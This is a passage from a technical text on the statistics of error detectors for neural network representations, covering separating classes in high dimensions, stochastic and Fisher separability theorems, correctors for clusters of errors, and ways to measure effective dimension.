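Builders of error detectors rarely have as many errors as normal examples, and this imbalance causes a separate problem. Suppose a builder has 1,000 normal examples and 20 errors, again with $D=2$ and $n=1000$, and assigns each new input to the nearer estimated mean. The average of the 20 errors lies about $\sqrt{1000/20}\approx7$ units from their true mean, so nearly every new input, error or not, is closer to the well-estimated normal mean. By Fan and Fan's formula, the detector catches about 0.1% of errors. Setting the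 threshold correctly removes most of this bias, but accuracy is then only 61%, compared with 58% for 20 examples of each kind. Accuracy would stay at 61% even with unlimited normal data, because the error mean would still be estimated from only 20 examples.

Fan and Fan also simulated the problem with 4,500 features, of which about 90 differed between the classes, many of them only slightly. Each of 100 runs had 30 training examples per class and 400 test examples. An independence rule using all the features misclassified 25.2% of the test examples. When they used only the features with the highest t-statistics (the difference between the sample means divided by its standard error), the error fell to 1.3% at the best number of features. A formula that chose the number from the training data kept about 30 features on average and had an error of 1.5%. When they weakened the shifts or added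 more features, the error with all features moved towards 50%.

The same approach worked on a leukaemia dataset with 7,129 gene measurements per patient and 38 training patients. It kept 11 genes and misclassified 1 of 34 test patients. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) still presents such screening as a way to cut accumulated noise when most coordinates carry no information.

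Screening depends on the difference being concentrated in a few coordinates, which is plausible for genes but less certain for a network's features. In the table's example, all coordinates are shifted by 0.2, but the standard error of each estimated difference is 0.32. Ranking the coordinates by t-statistic would mostly reflect noise, and discarding some of them would lose real evidence.

### Estimating the covariance as well

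The Fisher discriminant also needs $\Sigma$, which has about $n^2/2$ separate entries. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* gives a limiting error formula for this case. For round clouds and an ordinary estimate of $\Sigma$ from all $2m$ examples, the formula multiplies the quantity inside $\Phi$ by $\sqrt{1-n/(2m)}$. With $D=2$, $n=1000$ and 1,000 examples per class, estimating $\Sigma$ lowers accuracy from 79% to 72%. With 505 examples per class, just enough to invert the estimated matrix, accuracy is 53%.

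Bickel and Levina proved that the worst-case error of the estimated Fisher discriminant tends to one half as $n/m$, the ratio of coordinates to training examples, grows without limit, even if the populations are well separated. When $n$ exceeds $m$, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse, and the usual substitute uses only the directions in which the training examples vary. If the populations vary equally in every direction, those directions are random, and they contain a share of the mean difference that shrinks in proportion to $m/n$.

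In the same setting, the independence rule does much better. Let $K$ be the largest possible ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. Bickel and Levina show that the rule's worst-case accuracy approaches $\Phi(D\sqrt K/(1+K))$ if the logarithm of the number of coordinates is small compared with the number of examples. When $K=1$, this limit is the best possible accuracy. When $D=4$ and $K=30$, their rough figure for the leukaemia data, the limit is 76%, compared with 98% for a perfect Fisher discriminant.

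That seems to conflict with Fan and Fan's result that the independence rule can be as poor as guessing, but the two papers make different assumptions about the means. Bickel and Levina assume that the means decay along the list of coordinates at a known minimum rate, which lets them suppress noise by shrinking the later estimates towards zero. Fan and Fan don't assume this, so their warning is the relevant one for a builder who has no reason to expect such decay.

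Two methods reduce the penalty from estimating $\Sigma$. The first, regularisation, adds a constant to the diagonal of the estimated matrix before inverting it. For round clouds, a very large constant removes the covariance penalty entirely, so the formula with estimated means applies again. The second method is to estimate $\Sigma$ from normal inputs, which are usually plentiful, if errors plausibly have the same covariance. Neither method compensates for having too few errors to estimate their mean accurately.

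### Nearly perpendicular directions

High dimension has another benefit when there are many kinds of anomaly, because random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. If $x$ and $y$ are independent random points on the unit sphere in $n$ dimensions, their inner product $x\cdot y$ is the cosine of the angle between them. It has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt n$. By Lévy's inequality, as Gorban and Tyukin state,

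$$P(|x\cdot y|\ge\varepsilon)\le2\exp(-n\varepsilon^2/2).$$

With $n=1000$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, at most 1.4% of pairs are more than about 6 degrees away from a right angle.

Suppose each kind of anomaly shifts the mean by $D=4$ in its own direction, and a separate detector monitors each direction with a false positive rate of 1%. Each detector catches 95% of its own anomalies. If two directions have a cosine of 0.1, an anomaly of one kind raises the other detector's score by only 0.4, and that detector flags it 2.7% of the time. A builder can therefore tell the kinds apart by seeing which detector flags an input. In the plane, only two directions can be perpendicular to each other, so any third kind of anomaly must affect at least one of their detectors.

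The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$, though slowly at first. Gorban and Tyukin give a formula for how many random vectors will be nearly perpendicular to one another with a chosen probability. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a probability of at least one half, it guarantees 10 vectors in 1,000 dimensions, 139 in 2,048 and about 23,000 in 4,096. Here again $n$ should be the effective dimension. Real anomalies also don't shift representations in random directions. Blurring a picture of a cat may well shift its representation in much the same way as blurring a picture of a dog.

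Near-perpendicularity also means that a random direction will probably miss every kind of anomaly. With $D=4$ and $n=1000$, the gap between the means along such a direction is typically $4/\sqrt{1000}\approx0.13$, which gives an accuracy of about 52.5%. Fan and Fan prove that accuracy along a random direction tends to 50% when $D^2$ is small compared with $n$. In their simulation, the average error was 49.9%.

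### The 2026 theorem on embedding manifolds

*Stochastic Separability of Embedding Manifolds*, dated August 2026, claims a general result about two whole populations, where the earlier stochastic separation theorems dealt with single points. It starts from the observation that a network's representations of one kind of object tend to lie near a surface of low dimension, called a manifold. The theorem concerns two random vectors $X$ and $Y$ in $n$ dimensions and makes these assumptions:

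- The coordinates of $X$ are independent of one another, and so are those of $Y$.
- The total variance of each vector, summed over its coordinates, stays below a constant $C$ however large $n$ becomes.
- The means $\mu_X$ and $\mu_Y$ are different.
- The unit vector $w$ onto which we project the data satisfies the non-singularity condition $w\cdot(\mu_X-\mu_Y)\ne0$.

For any small $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ and a large enough $n$, the projection ranks a random pair correctly with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. A correct ranking means $w\cdot X>w\cdot Y$ if $\mu_X$ projects higher than $\mu_Y$, and $w\cdot X<w\cdot Y$ if it projects lower. The probability of a correct ranking is the projection's AUROC. The $1-\epsilon$ guarantee holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, and in the proof this second probability is over the random choice of $w$.

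The proof wrongly treats the gap between the projected means as fixed as the dimension $n$ grows. Its first step is correct. The squared coordinates of a random unit vector average $1/n$, so the variance of $w\cdot X$ averages at most $C/n$. For any fixed distance $t$, nearly all projected points therefore lie within $t$ of their projected mean once $n$ is large. The proof then sets $t$ to half the projected gap, which would rule out any overlap if the gap were fixed. But the squared gap averages $\lVert\mu_X-\mu_Y\rVert^2/n$, so the gap and the spread both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, and their ratio does not improve with dimension.

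The failure appears in a Gaussian example where every coordinate has variance $1/n$, so the total variance is 1, and the means are one unit apart. Along a random direction, the average AUROC is about 0.70 in any high dimension, and only about 2% of directions reach 0.95. Almost every random direction still satisfies the non-singularity condition, because the projected gap has zero probability of being exactly zero.

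The same work acknowledges that random directions are nearly perpendicular to the difference of the means, and treats this as a violation of the condition. It proposes starting from the line between the means and adding a limited amount of random noise. This works well in the Gaussian example. Along the line itself, the gap between the means is 1 and the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt n$, so with 100 coordinates the means are ten standard deviations apart. However, this method requires knowing the means, which brings back the problem of estimating them.

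Even with known means, the stated assumptions do not guarantee that separation grows with dimension. For example, the whole difference of one unit could lie in the first coordinate, which has variance 1, while the other coordinates do not shift and share a total variance of 1. If all the coordinates are Gaussian, every assumption holds, but $D=1$ in every dimension and no projection has an AUROC above 0.76. This is another case of a shift confined to a fixed set of coordinates.

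Bounded total variance can't separate two populations by itself, because total variance depends on the units. Dividing every vector by $\sqrt n$ turns a round Gaussian cloud with variance 1 in each coordinate into one with total variance 1. This also shrinks the distance between the means by the same factor and leaves the accuracy of every classifier unchanged. Dimension helps in the favourable example because the means stay a fixed distance apart while the variance along the line between them shrinks. The means then differ by one standard deviation in each coordinate, so the basic calculation from the start of this section applies with 1 in place of 0.2.

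A usable condition has to compare the projected gap between the means with the spread. If the gap along $w$ is $k$ times the standard deviation of $w\cdot(X-Y)$, Cantelli's inequality (an exercise in Bandeira and colleagues) guarantees an AUROC of at least $k^2/(1+k^2)$. This bound is 0.90 for $k=3$ and 0.99 for $k=10$, and it holds for any distributions with finite variance, even if their coordinates are dependent. It also supports the manifold paper's advice to train representations so that each class varies less, as long as training does not shrink the gap between the means at the same rate.

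## Separating one error, or a cluster of errors, from all normal inputs

Separating two populations requires enough examples of each to estimate where they lie, but often only one error is known. For this case, the stochastic separation theorems give the probability that a simple hyperplane has the error on one side and every recorded normal input on the other. They do not require an estimate of the errors' mean, because the error itself determines the hyperplane's direction.

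### Fisher separability

Suppose the builder has whitened the data, so that the mean of the normal inputs is at the origin, and has then rescaled all the vectors to fit inside the unit ball. Let $x$ be the representation of the known error and $y$ that of a normal input. The error $x$ is Fisher separable from $y$ with threshold $a$, where $0<a\le1$, if

$$a\,(x\cdot x) > x\cdot y.$$

The boundary is a hyperplane perpendicular to $x$ that crosses the line from the origin to $x$ at the point $ax$. After whitening, the Fisher direction from the normal mean to a single error is $x$ itself, which explains the name. A corrector built this way flags a new input $z$ when $x\cdot z\ge a\,(x\cdot x)$.

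The order of the two points matters. If $a=0.8$, $x=(0.6,0)$ and $y=(0.9,0)$, then $x$ is not separable from $y$, because $a\,(x\cdot x)=0.29$ is less than $x\cdot y=0.54$. But $y$ is separable from $x$, because $a\,(y\cdot y)=0.65$ is greater than $0.54$. An error fails the test when a normal input lies far enough from the origin in a similar direction.

### The excluded ball

For a given $y$, which errors fail? They are the points with $a\,(x\cdot x)\le x\cdot y$. Dividing by $a$ and completing the square turns this into

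$$\left\|x-\frac{y}{2a}\right\|^2\le\left(\frac{\lVert y\rVert}{2a}\right)^2.$$

This describes a ball whose diameter runs from the origin to $y/a$ and has length $\lVert y\rVert/a$. Since $y$ lies in the unit ball, the radius is at most $1/(2a)$. Volume in $n$ dimensions grows with the $n$th power of the radius, so the failing points fill at most $(1/(2a))^n$ of the unit ball's volume. With $a=0.8$, this bound is 39% in 2 dimensions, $6\times10^{-11}$ in 50 and $4\times10^{-21}$ in 100.

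The $N$ normal inputs give $N$ such balls, which together fill at most a share $N/(2a)^n$ of the unit ball, even if none of them overlap. If the error is equally likely to be anywhere in the unit ball, the probability that it fails to be separated from at least one normal input is also at most $N/(2a)^n$.

Errors don't spread evenly, so the theorem allows their density $\rho$ to exceed the uniform density up to a limit:

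$$\rho(x)<\frac{C}{r^n V_n},$$

where $V_n$ is the volume of the unit ball, $C$ is a constant and $r$ lies between $1/(2a)$ and 1. The probability of landing in one failing ball is then at most $C/(2ra)^n$. Adding up the balls again, the error is separable from all $N$ normal inputs with a probability above $1-\delta$ if

$$N<\frac{\delta\,(2ra)^n}{C}.$$

Gorban and colleagues proved this in their 2018 paper on linear discriminants. Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin worked it out for $a=0.8$, $r=0.75$, $C=1$ and a probability of 99% in *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds* (2020). The table gives their figures and the same calculation for $r=0.9$ and for errors spread evenly through the ball.

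| Dimensions | Density allowed, relative to uniform ($r=0.75$) | Normal inputs, $r=0.75$ | Normal inputs, $r=0.9$ | Normal inputs, uniform errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.7 | 0.06 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 50 | $1.7\times10^{6}$ | 91 | 828,180 | $1.6\times10^{8}$ |
| 100 | $3.1\times10^{12}$ | 828,180 | $6.8\times10^{13}$ | $2.6\times10^{18}$ |
| 200 | $9.7\times10^{24}$ | $6.8\times10^{13}$ | $4.7\times10^{29}$ | $6.7\times10^{38}$ |

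In ten dimensions with $r=0.75$ there is no guarantee even against a single normal input. Each further dimension multiplies the number by $2ra=1.2$.

### What $r$ and $C$ permit

The number $r$ controls how tightly the errors may cluster. Errors spread evenly over a smaller ball of radius $r$ would have a density $1/r^n$ times the uniform density on the unit ball. With $C=1$, the theorem allows a density up to this level anywhere in the unit ball. At $n=100$ and $r=0.75$, this limit is three trillion times the uniform density.

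$C$ allows a further factor that does not grow with $n$. With $C=100$, the number of normal inputs covered by the guarantee at 100 dimensions drops from 828,180 to 8,282. Adding 26 dimensions offsets this reduction.

The condition $r>1/(2a)$ matters more. Let $a=1$ and suppose there is a single normal input $y$ of length 1. If the errors are spread evenly through the ball whose diameter runs from the origin to $y$, then $r=1/2=1/(2a)$, and every error fails against $y$, however high the dimension.

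The theorem requires nothing of the normal inputs except that they lie in the unit ball. They can depend on one another, form clumps or drift over time. Real data streams are rarely independent draws from one distribution, a point Gorban and colleagues credit to Geoffrey Hinton. Only the error needs to be random, and its position must stay uncertain, to the degree set by $r$ and $C$, even for someone who knows every normal input.

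Separating every point in a set from all the others is harder, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of points. With the values in the first columns of the table, Grechuk and colleagues guarantee this separation for 910 points in 100 dimensions and 8.2 million in 200. They also point out that an attacker could use the same geometry.

### How cautious the guarantees are

These bounds are often far below what happens in practice. The earlier proof in *Stochastic Separation Theorems* (Gorban and Tyukin, 2017) relies on high-dimensional points concentrating in a thin shell. A hyperplane just below the chosen point cuts off a small cap of the ball, and the proof limits the chance that any other point falls in that cap. It guarantees, with probability above 99%, that each of 2.7 million points drawn uniformly at random from a 100-dimensional ball can be separated from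 all the others. The excluded-ball argument raises the number of points to 2.2 billion at $a=0.8$.

The change is larger still for independent coordinates between 0 and 1. With 500 dimensions and the greatest possible variance, the 2017 bound covers 141 points. Grechuk and colleagues raised this to 48.5 million by estimating the same probability more carefully. A small guaranteed number may reflect a crude proof, so it isn't evidence that separation fails.

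A second hyperplane extends the guarantee much further. If fewer than $n$ normal inputs remain on the wrong side of the first hyperplane, and the points are in general position, a second one at right angles to it can always separate them from the error. Gorban and Tyukin calculate that in 100 dimensions two hyperplanes separate a random point from $7\times10^{16}$ others, with a chance of failure below $5\times10^{-9}$. On average, at most about 30 points remain for the second hyperplane. However, the builder has to fit it to those particular points, so the result gives little assurance about new inputs.

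Instead of using Fisher's formula, one can search for the best hyperplane of any kind. Sidorov and Zolotykh (2020), in *Linear and Fisher Separability of Random Points in the d-dimensional Spherical Layer*, compared the two approaches on random points. The success rates were close for separating one point from 10,000 others, but unrestricted hyperplanes could separate every point in a set from the rest in noticeably fewer dimensions. Sidorov and Zolotykh also proved that the chance of failing to separate one random point from $N$ others in $n$ dimensions is below $N/2^n$, so 20 dimensions are enough for 10,000 points with 99% probability. The excluded-ball argument with $a=1$ gives the same figure for Fisher's rule in a uniform ball, so the search gains little for a single error.

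### The two conditions

Grechuk and colleagues name two informal conditions behind all these theorems. The distribution must have no heavy tails, and no region of small volume may have a large probability.

The theorem above excludes tails by assuming that the data lie in the unit ball, but anyone with real data has to rescale it to fit. If one normal vector is ten times as long as the typical vector, rescaling shrinks typical vectors to length 0.1. Errors of typical length then lie in a ball with only $10^{-n}$ of the unit ball's volume, so fitting the tail inside the unit ball breaks the limit on density.

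The second condition fails if the representations lie on a surface of lower dimension, because the surface has no volume. The usual remedy is to discard the directions in which the data hardly vary, so the $n$ in the table is at most the effective dimension.

Gorban and colleagues also proved a more general theorem for hyperplanes of any kind, under a condition they call smeared absolute continuity. The condition requires any convex region with an exponentially small share of the ball's volume to also have an exponentially small probability. With it, they answered Donoho and Tanner's open question about which distributions besides the Gaussian behave this way.

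Distributions on the whole space need a different limit on the tails. One broad class that meets such a limit is the log-concave distributions, for which the logarithm of the density never curves upwards. It includes the Gaussian, the double exponential and the uniform distribution on any convex body. For this class, the guaranteed number of points grows only like $\exp(b\sqrt n)$ for some constant $b$, whereas the exponent in the excluded-ball theorem is proportional to $n$. Doubling the exponent therefore takes four times as many dimensions instead of twice as many.

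Grechuk and colleagues show that this can't be improved much, using an example in which the coordinates are independent and have a double exponential distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Usually $x\cdot x$ is close to $n$ and $x\cdot y$ is far smaller, so the points are separable. But suppose the first coordinate of $x$ lies between $\sqrt n$ and $2\sqrt n$ and that of $y$ exceeds $3\sqrt n$. The first coordinate then adds at least $2n$ to $x\cdot y-x\cdot x$, while the others together subtract only about $n$, so $x$ is no longer separable. Because the double exponential density falls off slowly, this happens with probability roughly $\exp(-5.7\sqrt n)$. Among much more than $\exp(b\sqrt n)$ points, some pair will almost certainly have such first coordinates.

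With Gaussian coordinates, the same coincidence has a probability of about $\exp(-5n)$, so the exponent again scales with $n$. This also holds for all strongly log-concave distributions, where the logarithm of the density curves downwards at a fixed rate $\gamma$ or faster. A standard Gaussian has $\gamma=1$. For $\gamma=0.8$ and 200 dimensions, Grechuk and colleagues guarantee that 12 million points are all separable from one another with 99% probability.

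### Several errors at once

A working system makes more than one error, and handling each with a separate hyperplane soon requires many hyperplanes. *Knowledge Transfer Between Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues, 2017) proves theorems on removing a group of $m$ errors with a single hyperplane perpendicular to their average.

Suppose $m$ errors each have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, as random errors nearly are. By Pythagoras, their average has length $1/\sqrt m$, and each error extends $1/\sqrt m$ in the direction of that average. The hyperplane must be that close to the centre to include them all. If the normal inputs are spread evenly through the unit ball in $n$ dimensions, their positions along any fixed direction have a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt n$, so the errors are about $\sqrt{n/m}$ standard deviations from the centre. With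 $n=2000$, that distance is 45 standard deviations for a single error, 4.5 for a group of 100, and 2.2 for a group of 400. A hyperplane that includes the group of 400 would also flag about 1.3% of normal inputs.

Now let every pair of errors have an inner product of $\beta>0$, so that they point in partly the same direction. Each error then reaches

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(m-1)\beta}{m}}$$

along the average. This never falls below $\sqrt\beta$, however large the group. With $\beta=0.5$ and $n=2000$, the errors always stay at least 31 standard deviations out. Positively correlated errors can share a hyperplane for this reason, and large groups of uncorrelated ones cannot.

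The published guarantee for errors without any assumed correlation is much more conservative than this calculation. For $n=2000$ and 100,000 normal inputs, the guaranteed probability starts to fall once the group exceeds nine errors. Tyukin and colleagues attribute this to rough estimates and to considering only one kind of hyperplane. When they assumed moderate positive correlation, the guaranteed probability rose sharply.

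They also give a theorem for a more flexible hyperplane. If the builder projects the data onto the directions at right angles to all the differences between $k$ errors, the errors collapse into a single point. This uses up $k-1$ dimensions, and the theorem for one point then applies in the remaining $n-k+1$. With 2,000 dimensions and 100 errors, the projection removes 99 dimensions, which seems a very small loss.

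But the theorem assumes that the collapsed point has the same distribution as the normal inputs after projection, which is not true for independent errors. For Gaussian data, the collapsed point is the projected average of the errors, so each of its coordinates has variance $1/k$, compared with 1 for a normal input. It lies about $\sqrt{(n-k+1)/k}$ standard deviations from the centre, or 4.4 in this example. The flexible hyperplane puts all the errors at exactly the same distance, but it does not recover the distance lost by grouping them.

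The practical advice is to sort errors into clusters before separating them from normal inputs. Gorban and Tyukin (2018) divide the known errors into groups whose members are positively correlated on average and give each group its own hyperplane. They link this approach to a test on a pedestrian detector, in which error removal became less effective as they added randomly chosen errors to one group.

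### Clusters as solid bodies

The original theorem assumes that no small region has a large probability, and a tight cluster violates this assumption. Gorban, Grechuk and colleagues (2021), in *High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning*, treat each cluster as a solid body, so the distribution inside it no longer matters. Their theorem only requires uncertainty about where the centre of the error cluster lies.

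For balls of radius $R$, the proof is almost the same as before. The error cluster now fails if its centre lies in a ball with a radius of at most

$$\xi=\frac{1}{2a}+R\left(1+\frac1a\right),$$

and the guaranteed number of normal clusters is $\delta\,(r/\xi)^n/C$. With $a=r=0.9$, $C=1$, $R=0.1$ and a probability of 99%, that is 30 clusters in 50 dimensions and about 93,000 in 100. For single points ($R=0$), the number in 100 dimensions would be $9\times10^{18}$, so even a small radius is costly. Above $R=0.163$ there is no guarantee in any number of dimensions.

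Real clusters are unlikely to be round. Photographs of one kind of object may vary greatly in a few respects, such as lighting and angle, but little in most others. The same paper therefore also covers ellipsoidal clusters. A long shape need not be a problem. For example, if both ends of a line segment are on one side of a hyperplane, the whole segment is too, so separating an error from $N$ segments is no harder than separating it from $2N$ points, even if each segment crosses most of the ball.

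For ellipsoids, the theorem assumes that the axes shrink along the list from longest to shortest, with limits that do not depend on $n$. Let $z$ be the centre of a normal cluster, $a_i$ the half-lengths of its axes and $\theta_i$ the angles between those axes and $x$. The furthest that any point of the cluster reaches towards $x$ is given by

$$x\cdot z+\lVert x\rVert\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2\cos^2\theta_i}.$$

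Only a fixed number of axes are long. In high dimension, a random $x$ is almost at right angles to all of them and to $z$, so their terms are small. The terms for the remaining axes are also small because those axes are short. The chance that $x$ has a noticeable component along any of the long axes or centres is exponentially small in $n$, so a random point is separable from an exponentially large number of ellipsoids.

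Separating a whole cluster of errors from normal inputs also requires the position of the cluster's centre to remain uncertain even when the cluster's orientation is known. If the cluster's longest axis points towards the origin, which is the mean of the normal data, and its half-length is at least the distance from the centre to the origin, the cluster contains the origin. No hyperplane can then separate the whole cluster from the normal mean.

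This could easily happen. For example, if blur moves an image steadily away from the normal data, the cluster of blurred images will run from slightly blurred ones near the normal mean to badly blurred ones far from it. A hyperplane can still separate the badly blurred images from the normal data, but the theorem does not apply to the cluster as a whole.

Gorban and colleagues also extend the result to clusters with soft edges, where a small share of each cluster may fall on the wrong side of the boundary. They describe their estimates for ellipsoids as far from sharp, so the conditions for separation are more useful than the numerical estimates to someone building a detector.

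### Whether the rule catches the next error

The main objection is that separating a known error from known data doesn't show that the rule will catch the next error. The theorem strengthens this objection, because the conditions that make an error easy to separate from the normal inputs make it just as easy to separate from every other error. Suppose the next error is another point in the unit ball, and the first error's position is independent of it and meets the density condition. The corrector flags the second error only if the first is not Fisher separable from it. With the values in the table and 100 dimensions, the probability of this is at most $1/1.2^{100}$, or about 1 in 80 million.

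Grechuk and colleagues consider points at arbitrary positions, each shifted by random noise within a ball of radius $\varepsilon$. For 100,000 points and $\varepsilon=0.5$, they prove that hyperplanes can separate every point from the rest with a probability of at least 99.98% in 1,000 dimensions. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, their bound reaches 96% only at 20,000 dimensions. But each hyperplane is perpendicular to the noise added to its point, so a second copy of the same input with fresh noise would almost certainly fall on the other side.

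In their 2021 paper, Gorban and colleagues argue that errors form clusters. They drop the assumption of a smooth density because "the observable world consists of things", and they define generalisation as a corrector's ability to recognise new errors. If errors with a common cause fall in one cluster, a hyperplane that separates the whole cluster also catches its unseen members.

This answers the objection for a known cluster, but the theorem builds its hyperplane from the cluster's centre, and a builder has only the errors seen so far. The earlier calculation for groups shows how much this matters. Let all errors have length 1 and every pair, old or new, an inner product of $\beta$. A new error then reaches, on average,

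$$\frac{\beta\sqrt m}{\sqrt{1+(m-1)\beta}}$$

along the average of $m$ known ones. The table gives the distance of known and new errors from the normal mean for $n=2000$, in standard deviations of the normal inputs.

| $\beta$ | 1 known error: known | 1 known error: new | 10 known errors: known | 10 known errors: new | 100 known errors: known | 100 known errors: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
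| 0 | 44.7 | 0 | 14.1 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 44.7 | 2.2 | 17.0 | 5.9 | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| 0.2 | 44.7 | 8.9 | 23.7 | 16.9 | 20.4 | 19.6 |
| 0.5 | 44.7 | 22.4 | 33.2 | 30.2 | 31.8 | 31.5 |

With one known error, the theorem guarantees the same separation in every row, but the distance that matters for new errors ranges from 0 to 22. Even weak clustering is enough to catch new errors if the dimension is high. At $\beta=0.05$, the errors are still about 87 degrees apart, yet at a false positive rate of 1%, a rule built from one of them catches just under half of new errors, and a rule built from ten catches nearly all. In 100 dimensions, a new error with the same $\beta$ would be only 0.5 standard deviations out after one known error. To benefit from weak clustering, the builder has to lower the threshold well below $a=0.8$, because a rule built from one error flags another of equal length only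 when the cosine of the angle between them is at least $a$.

The theorems don't guarantee that $\beta$ is positive. Whether a system's errors cluster depends on why it makes them, and can only be determined from that system's data. The cluster theorems also assume that the error cluster could have been almost anywhere relative to the normal inputs. A network may label a blurred cat "fox" because it places the image among correctly labelled foxes. Such errors may well form a cluster, but its position isn't random, and it can overlap the normal inputs in any number of dimensions.

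## Checking whether a representation meets the conditions

The separation theorems assume that errors spread over many directions, without heavy tails or tight clumps. A builder can check much of this on a real representation before fitting a detector. A handful of errors is too few to measure how widely errors spread, so the builder usually has to measure normal inputs instead. Normal inputs are a reasonable substitute for misclassified inputs, which come from the same source, but a less reliable one for out-of-distribution inputs.

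### Effective dimension

Data on a straight line are one-dimensional, however many numbers describe each point. Grechuk and colleagues use this example to explain why the effective dimension, not the length of the vector, has to be large compared with the logarithm of the number of data points. For a million normal inputs, the natural logarithm is 13.8. The excluded-ball theorem requires 102 dimensions to separate an error from that many inputs with 99% probability at $a=0.8$, $r=0.75$ and $C=1$, or 40 if the errors spread evenly through the ball.

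Two common measures of effective dimension start from the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along the principal axes. The participation ratio and the effective rank are

$$\text{PR}=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},\qquad r_{\text{eff}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\hat\lambda_i\log\hat\lambda_i\Big),\qquad \hat\lambda_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j\lambda_j}.$$

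If $k$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, both measures equal $k$. Suppose instead that a vector of 1,000 numbers has variance 1 along each of ten axes and 0.0001 along each of the other 990. The eigenvalues add up to 10.099 and their squares to 10.00001, so the participation ratio is $10.099^2/10.00001=10.2$. The effective rank is 11.1. With a million normal inputs, this representation fails the condition, although 1,000 numbers would seem to be more than enough.

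A third measure tests separability directly. Albergante, Bac and Zinovyev (2019), in *Estimating the effective dimension of large biological datasets using Fisher separability analysis*, compute it as follows:

1. Subtract the mean and find the principal axes.
2. Keep the axes whose variance is at least a tenth of the largest.
3. Whiten the data and rescale every vector to length 1.
4. For each point $x$, find the share of other points $y$ with $x\cdot y>a$, which are the ones it is not Fisher separable from.
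5. Average these shares, and find the dimension of the sphere on which evenly spread points would have the same average.

On a sphere in $n$-dimensional space, the average share is approximately

$$\bar p_a=\frac{(1-a^2)^{(n-1)/2}}{a\sqrt{2\pi n}}.$$

At $a=0.8$, the expected proportion of inseparable pairs is 0.16% in ten dimensions, 0.0007% in 20, and about one in a trillion in 50, so no realistic sample in 50 dimensions would contain one. Albergante and colleagues therefore lower the threshold $a$ to 0.8 times the largest value at which the sample still contains inseparable pairs.

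The three measures can give widely different results. The table shows their values for the example above and for a version with more variance in the minor directions.

| Variance along each of the 990 minor axes | Participation ratio | Effective rank | Fisher-separability dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10.2 | 11.1 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 39 | 197 | 10 |

In the second row, the minor axes together hold half the total variance, but Step 2 still discards them, so the third measure doesn't change. Its value of 10 is useful if those axes contain only noise. But if blur shifts the representation by 0.5 along one of them, that is a shift of five standard deviations, and discarding the axis would remove a nearly perfect detector of blur. The safest choice is to measure the dimension after the same preprocessing that the detector will use.

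On real data, the separability measure can be well below the number of axes kept. Albergante and colleagues described 2,932 genes by their mutations in 945 breast tumours. Step 2 kept 34 axes, but the genes were only as separable as points on a 7-dimensional sphere. The method does not generally underestimate dimension. For points from a noisy 70-dimensional cube, it gave 68.7, while four methods based on distances between points gave 30 to 39.

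*Scikit-dimension* (Bac, Mirkes and colleagues, 2021) presents a free software package that includes both the participation ratio and the Fisher-separability measure. The paper applies 19 estimators to 521 datasets, finds large differences in their ranges, and suggests averaging the standardised results. The average shows whether a dataset's dimension is high or low relative to others, but does not give a value of $n$ to use in a theorem.

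Small samples make the participation ratio too low. For a round Gaussian cloud in $n$ dimensions, $m$ samples give a ratio of about $nm/(n+m)$. A cloud that fills 1,000 dimensions therefore has a measured ratio of about 91 with 100 samples, 500 with 1,000 and 909 with 10,000. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a corrected estimator and reports that its value does not depend on the sample size, including for the activations of a large language model. Without the correction, a builder can repeat the measurement on half the data. If the result drops noticeably, the full sample is probably too small.

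A high effective dimension also has a drawback. Bac and colleagues expect the curse of dimensionality to appear under the same condition, when the dimension is much larger than the logarithm of the number of points. A representation that suits separation by hyperplanes may therefore work poorly for nearest-neighbour distances.

### Tails and dense clusters

Heavy tails show up in the lengths of the whitened vectors. If the builder keeps $k$ directions, whitening makes the average squared length $k$. For a Gaussian cloud with $k=100$, nearly all lengths are between 8 and 12, so vectors at 30 or 40 in a histogram of the lengths indicate a heavy tail.

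Suppose 1% of the normal inputs come from a cloud five times as wide as the rest. After whitening in 100 dimensions, most normal inputs have length about 9, and the wide 1% have length about 45. An error of length 9 in a random direction is almost certain to be separable from any one of the shorter inputs at $a=0.8$, but it has about a 5.5% chance of being inseparable from each long one. Among 100,000 normal inputs there are 1,000 long ones, so the error will almost certainly be inseparable from some of them.

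That rules out perfect separation, but on average the hyperplane would flag only about 55 of the 100,000 normal inputs, a false positive rate of 0.055% that many applications could accept.

Rescaling all vectors to length 1 would remove the tail, but it would also discard any information in the lengths, which is what revealed the house numbers in one of Gillis and Spadon's networks. Step 3 of the separability measure does the same rescaling, so the measure can't detect heavy tails, and the builder has to check the lengths beforehand.

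The lengths should be measured on normal inputs that were not used to estimate the covariance. When the covariance across 100 directions is estimated from 200 inputs, new inputs from the same Gaussian distribution have a typical length of about 14 instead of 10, only because the estimate is poor. Small departures from perfect whitening matter less. Grechuk and colleagues note that separability doesn't change qualitatively as long as the remaining covariance matrix is well conditioned, meaning the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue is not too large.

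The individual shares from step 4 reveal dense clusters. If points are spread evenly over a sphere, they all have about the same share, so a histogram of the shares has a single narrow peak. Points in a dense cluster have much larger shares than the rest. In the gene data, most shares were close to zero, but a noticeable minority of genes remained inseparable from others even at $a=0.88$. A two-dimensional map of the data showed these genes in small clusters within a sparse cloud.

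The average can hide this pattern. Suppose 99% of the points fill 100 dimensions and the remaining 1% form one tight cluster. Each point in the cluster is inseparable from about 1% of the data, which makes the overall average about 0.01%. At $a=0.8$, that average corresponds to a sphere of 15 dimensions, even though 99% of the points fill 100.

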